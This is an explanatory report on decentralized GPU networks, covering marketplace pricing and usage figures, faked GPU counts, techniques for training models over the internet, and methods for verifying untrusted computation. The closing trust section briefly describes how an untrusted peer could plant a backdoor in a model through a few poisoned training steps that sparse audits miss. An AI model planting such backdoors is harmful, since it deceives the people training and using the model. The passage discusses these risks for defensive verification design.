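# Decentralized GPU networks for AI training and inference

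## What do decentralized GPU networks sell, and can it compete for renting GPUs and running models?

A decentralized GPU network pools or rents out graphics processors (GPUs) owned by many independent parties. GPUs do most of the arithmetic in modern AI, in both training and inference. Training uses data to set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Many of the networks keep their accounts on a blockchain and pay machine owners in a crypto token. Their backers promise cheap capacity that no single company controls.

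Decentralized networks can use the same machines as a data center, but the connections between them are slower. Links between AI servers in one building carry hundreds of gigabits per second, while a home connection carries tens to hundreds of megabits. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A 400-gigabit link moves that in about three seconds and a 100-megabit home line in about three hours, so a job suits scattered machines only if they rarely need to exchange that much data.

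People use "decentralized" for three largely unrelated arrangements. In a rental marketplace, the machines have many owners, but a customer typically rents one machine, or a few in the same building, to run a private job. In decentralized training, machines that belong to different parties train a single model over the internet. In multi-site training, a large AI company links several of its own data centers, so control stays with one company. A marketplace could thrive even if nobody ever trained a model over the internet, and most of what the crypto networks sell today is plain rental.

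### How the marketplaces work

Akash is the easiest to examine because its orders and leases are on a public blockchain. It runs a reverse auction, in which the sellers bid. Akash's *How does the Marketplace work?* describes the steps. A customer, or tenant, writes a file that describes the job and its price terms, then submits it with a small deposit, which creates an order on the blockchain. Each provider's software checks whether its machines fit the order. If they do, it bids and puts down its own deposit. Most bids arrive within 30 to 120 seconds, according to Akash's *Providers & Leases*. The tenant picks a bid, not necessarily the cheapest, which creates a lease. Only then, the tenant sends the full instructions directly to the provider, which starts the software. Rent accrues with every block, about every six seconds, and comes out of the tenant's deposit. The job stops if the deposit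 runs out, and the tenant gets back any remainder if either side closes the lease.

Providers lock up tokens only while a bid or lease is open. A provider that disappears halfway through a job loses the remaining rent but has no standing collateral to forfeit.

Tenants can pay by credit card, and Akash's token, AKT, stays mostly in the background. Since March 2026, the system has used tenants' money to buy AKT and destroy it, while issuing a dollar-denominated credit that the provider later redeems for AKT. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value* describes the purpose as tying the token's value to real use.

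Io.net gathers GPUs from data centers, crypto miners and other owners and lets customers combine them into clusters. Own Your Mind, a newsletter that scores these networks on decentralization, reports that io.net has hardware in more than 138 countries but that its core platform is centralized. Render started by serving 3D artists, who pay GPU owners to render images. Frames can be rendered independently, so the work is easy to divide among GPUs. Render added AI work later. Aethir aims at larger customers. Impossible Finance's *Aethir Research Report* lists data centers, miners and individuals among its suppliers, and AI training, inference, gaming and virtual phones as its target markets.

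### The price of an H100

Nvidia's H100, a data-center GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, is the best GPU for comparing prices because nearly every provider rents it out. The table uses the average bid from Akash's *GPU Rental Pricing* and rivals' prices from *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), which were collected for Akash's own website. It also includes a conventional GPU cloud's list price from *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026), Amazon's prepaid rate from *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (IntuitionLabs, 2025), median prices from *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), and an index of completed rentals from *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026).

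| Seller or measure | Dollars per H100-hour | Date in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai, interruptible | from 1.73 | September 12 | Narahari |
| Lium, median | 1.79 | November | Sarı |
| RunPod | 1.99–2.89 | September 12 | Narahari |
| Akash, average bid | 2.73 | November 25 | Akash |
| Massed Compute | 2.73 | October 8 | Mills |
| Completed rentals, specialist GPU clouds | 2.74 | October 16 | EconoTimes |
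| Lambda | 3.29–3.99 | September 12 | Narahari |
| Median on-demand list price | 3.92 | November | Sarı |
| Amazon, prepaid blocks | 5.97 | October | IntuitionLabs |
| Amazon, on demand | 6.88 | September 12 | Narahari |

Akash is 60% cheaper than Amazon's on-demand price, the comparison the networks like to advertise, and 30% below the median list price. But list prices overstate what people pay. Customers of conventional specialist clouds were paying $2.74 in mid-October, one cent more than Akash's average bid. The samples and machines differ. RunPod's prices are for a slower version of the H100 than Akash's, and Vast.ai's cheapest hosts can interrupt a job. Still, buyers who already compare prices will find no general discount on Akash.

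The lowest prices in the table support one part of the backers' case, that pooling other people's hardware can make H100s very cheap to rent. Vast.ai rents out machines owned by many independent hosts, and so does Lium, which runs on the crypto network Bittensor. But Vast.ai is an ordinary company with no token of its own, so the low prices don't depend on a token.

Akash looks more competitive on consumer cards. Its average for an RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, was $0.36 an hour, a quarter below the $0.48 median that Sarı reports. Prices have also been changing across the market. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a surge in demand for GPUs in early 2026, and one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March. On Akash, the average bid for an 80-gigabyte A100, the H100's predecessor, rose from $1.49 to $1.67 over three weeks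 in November.

### How much Akash actually rents out

In *Akash*, the network's own review of 2025, Javed leads with a 466% rise in deployments, to 3.1 million. But a deployment is only a request for a lease, which is the actual sale, and new leases rose 2.2%, from 123,342 to 126,025. Requests per lease rose from between four and five in 2024 to 25 in 2025, while deployments active at the end of the year fell by 69%. Javed interprets all this as a shift to short inference jobs started by AI agents. That would explain the fall in active deployments, but not the nearly flat number of new leases, since even a ten-second job needs a lease. Automated requests that never became rentals fit the figures better.

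Customers spent $3.15 million on Akash in 2025, up from $1.38 million, because the average lease more than doubled in value. But lease income then fell from $851,700 in the third quarter of 2025 (BlockEden.xyz, 2026) to $253,250 in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Messari relayed by TokenPost. At $2.73 an hour, $253,250 would rent about 43 H100s around the clock for the quarter. Javed (2026) announced in *Akash Network* that total spending on Akash had passed $5 million by then.

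Published figures for utilization, the share of GPUs in use, conflict. Javed gives 60% for 2025, and BlockEden.xyz gives more than 80% heading into 2026. Messari gives 33.7% for early 2026, but the same summary lists 84 of 334 GPUs in use, which is 25%. The quarterly declines it reports imply that roughly 197 of 786 were in use in the last quarter of 2025, also 25%. Perhaps the higher figures cover only the GPUs in demand. Akash's price list also includes cards as weak as a two-gigabyte GTX 1050, at two cents an hour, which is unlikely to be rented often.

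The base is small, whichever percentage is right. indiebuidl's *Akash Network AKT* (2026) counted 249 GPUs on June 23, 119 of them active, and AMBCrypto (2026) found 217 available around the same period. About thirty standard eight-GPU servers would hold them all. Capacity more than halved during the months when GPUs were hardest to find elsewhere. Owners of good cards may have found better-paying customers directly, or they may have left because demand on Akash was weak. Either explanation is discouraging for a network whose purpose is to bring out spare supply.

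Aethir claimed in 2025 to be earning more than $100 million a year, far more than Akash has ever reported. Aethir sells mostly to enterprises through individually arranged deals.

### Phantom GPUs and failed rentals

Hardware counts deserve more suspicion than revenue, as io.net shows. In April 2024 the investor Martin Shkreli got four different counts of the network's GPUs, according to Chainspot: 7,648 when trying to rent them, 11,107 by hand count, an unchanging 69,415, and 564,306. Io.net's chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, replied that users had faked GPUs to collect rewards, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. CryptoRank reported that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that testing reduced a claimed total of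 over half a million nodes to 120,000.

The incentive is easy to see. Participants expected io.net to hand out tokens according to the hardware they contributed, so an imaginary GPU had a cash value even if no customer ever rented it. In early 2026 io.net claimed more than 300,000 verified GPUs. How many of them customers were paying for is the more useful number, and it remains obscure. (Proving that a remote machine is real and did its work honestly is a technical problem in its own right.)

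Independent reviews have been negative. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rents from GPU clouds and grades them, tried Akash for its November 2025 ratings. In *Akash Network*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel report that they could not get an H100 or the newer H200 at all, and that nobody bid on their request for a single 4090 in the few hours they waited. They judged Akash "basically not ready for any workloads". In *Aethir*, they found that the company made buyers fill out a form to buy GPU time and had no security attestation.

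SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* puts both networks in its Underperforming tier, along with Salad, which rents out gaming PCs. The tier also includes non-crypto providers such as Massed Compute and the large European hosts OVHcloud and Hetzner. Vast.ai and RunPod earned Bronze, the lowest grade that the firm recommends. Io.net does not appear. These grades describe 2025, and *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) provides a newer round. Akash's stock has improved in at least one respect, since H100 bids there ran from $2.04 to $3.16 in early November 2026, but it still quotes no hourly price for Nvidia's newer B200 and B300.

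SemiAnalysis also tried GPU.net, another crypto marketplace. The testers traced its "North America" machine to a conventional cloud's data center in Montreal and its "Australia" machine to another company's data center in Melbourne. A network that resells conventional clouds can add convenience, but it has no supply of idle hardware that would let it charge less than they do.

### What a useful hour costs

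The listed price of a GPU covers an hour of access, including any time lost to crashes, restarts and slow downloads. Suppose, as an illustration, that a GPU costs $1.50 an hour and does useful work 60% of the time. A useful hour then costs $1.50 ÷ 0.6 = $2.50, so a machine at $2.40 an hour that loses no time is the better deal. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) counts downtime as part of the price even for conventional clusters.

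Unreliable machines are a bigger problem for jobs that need many of them at once. If each machine has a 99% chance of lasting through a job and failures are independent, the chance that all 64 machines in a job last is 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%. With eight machines, it is 92%. Saving progress regularly lets the job resume from the last save, but every restart still wastes paid time on all the machines that did not fail.

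In its documentation, Akash advises tenants whose provider stops responding to wait 15 to 30 minutes and then redeploy elsewhere. It describes uptime above 95% as good, which allows almost 36 hours of downtime a month. For training on several servers, Akash steers customers toward reserved clusters with fast internal links, guaranteed uptime and a custom quote. These clusters are a sensible product, but conventional clouds sell nearly the same thing.

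### Running models on scattered machines

Inference avoids most of these problems if the model fits on one machine. A model with 30 billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, takes up 15 gigabytes and runs on a single RTX 4090. Each prompt and answer is a few kilobytes of text, which any home internet connection can carry, and the machines never need to contact each other. If one of 64 machines drops out, the service loses 1/64 of its capacity and sends the interrupted requests to the others. A machine's owner may still be able to read the prompts it processes.

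Larger models have to run across several machines. In pipeline parallelism, each peer (participating machine) holds some of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. These transfers are small. For a model that represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as 8,192 two-byte numbers, each handover is 16 kilobytes, which takes about a millisecond to send over a 100-megabit-per-second line. The main problem is delay, because the model has to finish one token before it can begin the next, and each token has to pass through every machine in turn. With ten machines that each take 50 milliseconds to compute and forward, a token takes half a second, so one user gets two tokens a second, slower than most people read. The operator can serve ten users at once, with each machine working on a different user's request, for a total of 20 tokens a second.

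Petals, which Borzunov and colleagues introduced in 2022, runs large language models across volunteers' computers. With 14 servers across Europe and North America, it ran the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM at about 0.8 tokens a second for one user. Someone with a single GPU would otherwise have had to move the model's layers in and out of its memory, which produced less than 0.2 tokens a second. Petals later reached up to six tokens a second with Llama 2, a model less than half the size. It was useful to researchers who had no other access to such models, but far too slow for a commercial chatbot.

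The same trade-off appears over much shorter distances in exo, software that joins the computers in a home or office. In its developers' own tests of December 2024, with a small Llama model, one user's speed fell from about 49 tokens a second on one Mac to about 40 on three, while total output for many simultaneous requests more than doubled. With very fast cables, adding machines can raise one user's speed too. A year later the hardware reviewer Jeff Geerling ran a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model through exo at about 20 tokens a second on one Mac Studio and about 32 on four. Those four stood side by side, joined by Thunderbolt cables that no internet connection can match.

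So the commercial services mostly keep each model in one place. AkashML, which opened in November 2025, lets developers send requests to open models without renting or managing a GPU. Javed puts its price at $2 to $4 per million tokens and compares it with $15 for OpenAI's GPT-4, which was old and expensive by then. AkashML competed mainly with other hosts of the same open models, many of which charged less than a dollar per million tokens. Javed reports that it handled 1.7 billion tokens a day in early 2026 through OpenRouter, a broker that distributes requests among hosts. Even at $2 per million, that volume would have brought in about $306,000 over a full quarter, more than all of Akash's lease revenue for the period, so either the figure was a peak or most of those tokens sold for much less.

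### Paying the owners of gaming PCs

The newest schemes use computers that people already have at home. In February 2026 Akash (2026) opened early access to Homenode, which pays owners of RTX 4090 and 5090 machines. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* describes two more newcomers, Far Labs and Evolving Edge, and an established company, Salad, which lists more than 60,000 consumer GPUs active each day. Far Labs intends to split models across machines and claims a latency of 100 milliseconds or less. If that is the full time to generate a token, one user gets about ten tokens a second, which is usable, but if it covers only a single hop between machines, the product will be slower than Petals was at its best.

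Market prices suggest that owners would earn much less than the "something close to minimum wage" that Tom's Hardware says they might, though it also calls the profitability of these schemes unproven. A 4090 rents for $0.36 an hour on Akash, a twentieth of the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. If the PC draws half a kilowatt and electricity costs $0.18 per kilowatt-hour, the owner has $0.27 left from each rented hour. If customers rent it for a quarter of the day, roughly what Messari's counts imply for Akash as a whole, the owner makes about $590 a year before the platform's cut and wear on the card. That may be welcome to someone who bought the machine to play games, but someone who bought a 4090 to rent out, at its original price of about $1,600, would need nearly three years to recover the money, even if rents held up.

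## How can a model be trained over ordinary internet connections, and how good are the results?

The usual way to share training among machines is data parallelism. Each peer holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. After every batch, it computes a gradient, a list with one number for each parameter, used to adjust that parameter. The peers average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so the copies stay identical.

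Skeptics point to the size of the gradients that computers must exchange. For a model with 10 billion parameters, a gradient in 32-bit numbers is 320 gigabits. Sending it takes about 53 minutes at 100 megabits per second, and a training run has many thousands of steps. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 this way over typical home uploads of 60 megabits per second would take about 5,000 years.

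The arithmetic is correct if peers send every number at full precision after every step. If they instead synchronize once every 100 steps and send 8-bit numbers, communication time falls 400-fold, to an average of about 8 seconds per step.

Researchers were working on training over ordinary internet connections before most of today's crypto networks existed. Hivemind, an open-source library that grew out of a 2020 paper by Ryabinin and Gusev, lets scattered computers find each other and average their updates. In 2021 Diskin and colleagues built DeDLOC on Hivemind and trained a Bengali language model with volunteers. In 2022 the company Together fine-tuned GPT-JT, a 6-billion-parameter model, over one-gigabit links. A year later, SWARM showed how to divide a model among unreliable machines.

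### Synchronizing less often

DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the basis of most later work. All peers start a round with the same parameters, θ. Peer *m* then takes a number of inner steps alone, using an ordinary optimizer on its own data, and ends up with parameters θₘ. The difference is its pseudo-gradient:

Δₘ = θ − θₘ

In the outer step, the peers average the pseudo-gradients and treat the result as if it were a gradient. With *M* peers and an outer learning rate α, the simplest version is:

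new θ = θ − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M

If α is 1, this averages the peers' models. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries part of the previous outer steps' movement into the next one and gives much better models than plain averaging. The method is still an approximation because the copies drift apart during the inner steps, but according to Epoch AI, Douillard and colleagues ran up to 500 inner steps per outer step with only a small loss of quality.

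The startup Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train the first 10-billion-parameter model trained collaboratively across the globe. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a run on 1 trillion tokens with up to 14 peers at a time. Each peer was a data-center server with eight H100s, and Prime Intellect chose who could join. The peers took 100 inner steps per round and exchanged 8-bit numbers. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each INTELLECT-1 round took about 38 minutes of computing and 8.3 minutes of synchronizing, so the GPUs were computing 82% of the time. Communication averaged five seconds per step, a little better than the estimate above because the servers had faster connections.

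INTELLECT-1 was a weak model. It scored 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. But Epoch AI rates it about equal to a small Qwen coding model from the same period that took a similar amount of computation to train, which suggests that INTELLECT-1 was weak mainly because it was trained with little computation.

### Sending only part of each update

With Nous Research's DeMo optimizer, peers still communicate after every step, but they send only the largest parts of their updates. The smaller parts accumulate until they are large enough to send. Nous calls its wider family of such methods DisTrO and runs them on Psyche, a network that coordinates training through the Solana blockchain. The updates travel directly between machines.

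Psyche's first big run was Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens. It did worse than LLaMA-2-7B, which is less than a fifth its size, on all seven benchmarks that Lidin and colleagues used. Nous Research ended the run and announced a move "from provability to performance" in *The Next Phase of Psyche*. The network was able to keep a run of that size going, but there was no matching centralized run, so it's hard to say how much of the poor result came from the compression and how much from the data or the training recipe.

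SparseLoCo combines both kinds of saving. It has inner and outer steps like DiLoCo, but each peer divides its pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each. It rounds those to two bits and needs another 12 bits to give each one's position in the block, since 2¹² = 4,096. The saving is therefore:

(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) = 131,072 / 896 ≈ 146

The peer keeps a record of what it didn't send. In the next round, it multiplies that record by 0.95 and adds it to the new pseudo-gradient before choosing what to send, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent. With 30 inner steps per round, peers send about 4,400 times less data than if they sent full 32-bit gradients after every step.

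Covenant AI used SparseLoCo to train Covenant-72B on 1.1 trillion tokens. The run was permissionless, so anyone with the necessary hardware could join, and a scoring system determined whose updates counted. Each round had an average of 16.9 contributing peers and a maximum of 20, and at least 70 peers took part at some point. Each peer needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center GPUs because of the memory that training requires. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, or about 1.15 terabytes for this model. A server with eight B200s rents for about $50 an hour.

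| Model | Where trained | Parameters | Tokens | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10B | 1T | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
| Consilience | Internet | 40B | 1.2T | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72B | 1.1T | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65B | 1.4T | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | One cluster | 7B | 2T | 45.1 | 76.2 | 41.7 |
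| LLaMA-2-70B | One cluster | 70B | 2T | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |

The scores are percentages from Lidin and colleagues. Covenant-72B scored far higher than the earlier decentralized models and about the same as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. It was trained on little more than half as many tokens as LLaMA-2-70B, but its training data was newer and included instructions and mathematics in a final phase, so the comparison can't show that SparseLoCo is as efficient as ordinary training. After further training for chat, Covenant-72B scored 63.9% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 79.0% for K2's chat version.

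The run's reported speed is harder to accept because it doesn't fit the reported bandwidth. Lidin and colleagues report that peers computed for 20 minutes and communicated for 70 seconds per round, so they spent 94.5% of the time computing. They also say each peer was limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At those limits, uploading one of this model's updates, which are about 2 gigabytes, would take two minutes and 23 seconds, and downloading the updates of 19 other peers would take another ten minutes. Their figure for an earlier 8-billion-parameter model has the same problem, since they report 12 seconds for an exchange whose upload alone should take 16.

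They don't explain the gap. Both figures would roughly fit if the limits applied to each of a peer's eight GPUs separately, but this is a guess. If the limits applied to each peer as a whole, and uploads and downloads happened one after the other, the GPUs would have been computing only about 62% of the time.

### Splitting the model among peers

Pipeline parallelism splits the model across peers, so no peer needs a server large enough to hold all of it. In training, gradients also have to pass back through the peers. Delay matters less than in a chatbot because the system can keep many batches moving through the pipeline at once.

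SWARM, which Ryabinin and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts several peers on each stage and sends work to whichever are available, so losing one peer slows the run without stopping it. It also benefits from larger models, which spend relatively less time communicating because doubling a model's width doubles the data passed between stages but quadruples the computation within them. Its inventors call this the square-cube law. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) cites a 1.3-billion-parameter model that SWARM trained over 200-megabit links at about half the normal speed.

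Long's company, Pluralis, has taken this furthest. Its Pluralis-8B represents each token as 5,120 numbers, so a 4,096-token passage produces 671 megabits of data at every boundary between stages. Sending this at 200 megabits per second takes more than three seconds, while a peer typically needs about 0.3 seconds to process it. Pluralis therefore constrains the layers so that everything they add to a token's 5,120 numbers lies in a fixed space of about 51 dimensions. The sender transmits 51 coordinates, and the receiver reconstructs all 5,120 numbers exactly. The constraint removes some of the model's flexibility, leaving it with 8.6 billion trainable parameters where an unconstrained model would have about 12 billion.

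Peers on the same stage also have to keep their copies of its parameters similar. Every 20 steps, they average 5% of the parameters while they continue training, so they average each parameter once every 400 steps.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pluralis-8B trained on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, finishing on June 23, 2026. The run used 330 outside machines, about 60 at a time. It processed around 170,000 tokens a second, with 63% of the efficiency of an H100 cluster per unit of rated computing power. That efficiency is impressive for machines that kept joining and leaving, but the total throughput was small, equal by the same measure to that of about 26 H100s in one place. Renting those H100s for 40 days would have cost about $68,000 at the $2.74 per GPU-hour that customers of specialist clouds were paying in October.

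Pluralis supplied 44 of the machines itself, running the first and last stages and four machines on each of the five stages in between. The first and last stages alone had 30% of the computing power. Many of the outside machines can't have been ordinary home computers, since the median one had 504 gigabytes of main memory. Pluralis says that its runs include rented cloud machines as well as GPUs at home. Of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join, 208 got in, and the rest were kept out mostly because the run was full.

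Pluralis's 8B model learned almost as well as a centralized version with the same compression and averaging, judging by training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Pluralis ran the centralized version for only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Because both versions used compression, the comparison isolates the effect of unreliable machines but doesn't show whether compression hurt training. In a separate test on a 1-billion-parameter model, training with and without compression gave matching loss curves over about 10,000 steps. Pluralis stopped the 8B run well before the end of its planned learning-rate schedule, so the final model is probably not as good as the same method could produce.

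Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a newer run, Pluralis-13B, from September 2026. It used 62.4 billion training tokens, fewer than five per parameter, compared with nearly 60 for Pluralis-8B. Pluralis describes the run as a systems test, mainly of a design in which peers pass work directly to each other instead of through separate coordinating machines.

Orion-100B seems to be the largest run. Its developer, Macrocosmos, previously ran a contest on Bittensor in which each participant trained a whole model alone and the winner took the reward. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes the replacement, a pipeline in which participants train one model together. In Cruz's *Orion-100B*, Macrocosmos reports training at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data-center setup.

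But Orion was only a speed test. *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, an enthusiastic account from the Bittensor news site TAO Daily, reports that Orion processed 1.1 billion tokens in about two days before Macrocosmos stopped it for cost reasons. Covenant-72B was trained on a thousand times as many, which would take almost four years at Orion's 9,000 tokens a second. Orion's 48 GPUs were also in five US data centers, an easier setting than the "globally distributed" one Cruz describes. Orion does show that a 100-billion-parameter model can be trained at a reasonable pace on single A100s, at $1.25 an hour each, but nobody yet knows how good the finished model would be.

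### Starting from an existing model

Many developers adapt an open model, which takes much less computation than training one from scratch. Nous made a more direct comparison this way, training Hermes 4.3 from ByteDance's 36-billion-parameter Seed-OSS once in a conventional cluster and once on Psyche. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that the Psyche version did better on a set of benchmarks. The 24 Psyche nodes processed 144,000 tokens a second and did all their communication while computing, so it added no delay.

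This is better evidence than Consilience, because both versions started from the same model. However, the centralized version used the AdamW optimizer and the Psyche version used DisTrO. One pair of runs can't show that decentralization itself improved the model, and the Psyche nodes were in data centers. Still, Nous found no sign of a large penalty from decentralized training. Pluralis also reports a way to adapt existing open models over links of about 200 megabits per second. It says the method matches the results of uncompressed training with more than 40 times the throughput.

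Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines especially well. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so it can happen on separate machines that send back only text. Those machines need fresh copies of the model. A copy of a 32-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, is 64 gigabytes and takes about 85 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the machines can keep working with a copy that is a few updates old while the new one downloads.

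Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, starting from the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ. Epoch AI counts more than 800 nodes in the run. The machines generating attempts used four times as much computation as those updating the model, partly because Prime Intellect discarded groups of attempts that were all equally good or bad, since they were no use for training.

Prime Intellect had already built software for decentralized training, but it went back to a single cluster for the larger INTELLECT-3, its most ambitious model. The likeliest explanation is that a cluster was more efficient and the company could get one. INTELLECT-3 has 106 billion parameters, so a fresh copy at two bytes per parameter is 212 gigabytes and takes 28 minutes to send even at a full gigabit per second, compared with seconds inside a cluster. The switch doesn't mean that the decentralized method had failed.

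### What more peers cost

Saving bandwidth makes training less efficient. According to Epoch AI, going from one copy of the model to eight in DiLoCo is equivalent to losing a third of the computation, so a run needs about 1.5 times as much to reach the same quality. If each further eightfold increase multiplies the computation needed by 1.5 again, 10,000 copies would need six times as much as one copy. By the same calculation, Covenant's 17 peers would need 1.7 times as much, although this is based on plain DiLoCo and SparseLoCo may do better.

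Adding volunteers does not always speed up training. The last stage of Pluralis's pipeline was the slowest, but Avraham and colleagues decided against giving it more machines because the extra copies of that stage would have drifted further apart and slowed learning by more than they sped up the computation.

*SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce this loss by having each copy exchange selected parameters with a few others chosen at random each round. As the number of copies grows, each contacts more of the others but keeps its messages small. Quality fell less than when copies exchanged whole models, but the main comparison used 32 copies of a model with only 134 million parameters.

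Failures can also hold up training, because in ordinary DiLoCo every peer has to wait for the slowest one before the next round. Covenant kept more peers active than it needed, about 24 on average, so that another could quickly replace one that dropped out. Pluralis skipped machines that failed to respond and removed any that missed two out of three averaging rounds. When many contributors left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly and then recovered without intervention.

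Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a more general remedy. Each group of machines, called a learner, trains its own copy of the model without stopping to wait. A central synchronizer collects one fragment of the model at a time. Once a minimum number of learners have sent their versions, it waits for a short grace period if there is time, then merges the versions it has, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data. It sends the merged fragment back, and each learner overwrites its own version and continues training. A learner that fails misses some merges and catches up when it returns.

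The DeepMind team simulated failures on up to 2.4 million chips. At that size, if each chip fails once a year on average, one fails every 13 seconds. Standard data-parallel training then spent only 18% of the time on useful work, or 40% if it could drop the failed section and continue with the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo spent 80% of the time on useful work with eight learners and 86% with 16. With 150,000 chips the gain was smaller, from 88% to 99%.

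The real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips and reduced the batches to imitate the simulated failures. Model quality stayed close to that of standard training. The design suits a company linking its own data centers, because every learner must accept whatever the central synchronizer sends, and the synchronizer must rely on the learners' reports of how much work they did.

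## Can a network trust the machines and the people it depends on?

A network that pays strangers for computing can't trust their machines' reports the way a company can trust reports from its own data centers. A stranger might run a smaller model than the customer ordered, copy another peer's update, or plant a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a particular phrase triggers). The simplest check, repeating the work, doubles the cost.

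Checking a random sample of jobs takes less computing, but it deters cheating only if the network can penalize the providers it catches. Suppose cheating saves a provider $1 per job and the network rechecks one job in 20. A provider that always cheats saves about $20 for each time it is caught, so the penalty has to be larger than that.

### Why honest machines disagree

Checking a machine's work by repeating it is difficult because two machines that both do the work correctly can return different answers. Computers round after nearly every operation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds back down each time, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. GPUs split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different GPUs split them differently.

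In training, these small differences build up from step to step. A checker can tolerate some difference, which may let falsified results pass, or it can require every machine to do its arithmetic in the same order, which slows them all down.

### Proof-of-learning and how it broke

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a trainer save the model's parameters at regular intervals and record which data it used in between. A verifier loads one saved copy, repeats the training up to the next, and accepts the segment if its result is close enough to the trainer's. To reduce computation, the verifier can repeat only the segments in which the parameters changed most, since a forged record would probably contain some large changes. The paper argues that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training.

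Five months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang and colleagues, 2021) refuted that claim by forging records with much less computation. One of its attacks uses fake saved copies of the model so close together that the gaps between them fall within the tolerance, along with doctored data that barely changes the model. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that a verifier could block this attack by demanding more frequent copies, but it also presented attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings. All seven inventors of proof-of-learning co-wrote this second paper, which concluded that nobody can make the method provably secure without a better theory of how training behaves, including how much honest runs vary.

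### Verde's referee

The company Gensyn makes the arithmetic identical instead. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, describe a system in which a customer gives the same job to at least two providers. If the results match, the customer accepts them. If they differ, a referee looks for the point where they diverged:

1. The providers send hashes (short digital fingerprints) of copies they saved along the way. The referee finds the first mismatch, and the providers rerun that segment while saving more copies, until they have narrowed the dispute to one training step. With 20 copies at each level, the reruns add less than 6% to the work.
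2. The providers send hashes for every operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first one where they disagree and, if they agree on its inputs, recomputes only that operation.

The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources that the model needs, so the customer can often act as referee. The customer gets the right answer as long as at least one provider is honest. If all the providers collude or rent from the same faulty data center, they can return the same wrong answer without triggering a dispute.

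Gensyn's RepOps library fixes the order of operations so that different GPUs produce identical results, but it increased the time needed to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on an A100 by 126%. With this slowdown, two providers using RepOps cost about 4.5 times as much as one unchecked provider working without it. The 2025 version also supported only 32-bit numbers and one GPU per provider.

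Gensyn has since extended RepOps to clusters. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 48 H100s so that anyone can replay any step on a single computer, even a Mac, and get identical bits. Training was about five times slower than with ordinary optimized software, or nearly seven times slower with hashing, which the actual run used.

Replaying the whole training run on one machine would take far too long, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check separate steps. Together, the volunteers would need to check nearly every step. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few pieces of data are enough to plant a backdoor, and that auditors who check a random 1% of steps have a 99% chance of missing a single altered one. Even a complete audit only confirms that the developer used the published data, so someone still has to check that data for poisoning.

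### Fingerprints for inference

Inference is easier to check than training. A model writes its answer one token at a time, but a checker that already has the answer can run all the tokens through the model at once. According to *INTELLECT-2* (2025), this makes checking an answer up to 100 times faster than generating it.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), from Prime Intellect, has the provider take the 128 largest values from the model's last layer once every 32 tokens and encode them in 258 bytes. The checker computes the same values and compares them, allowing for small differences. The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least.

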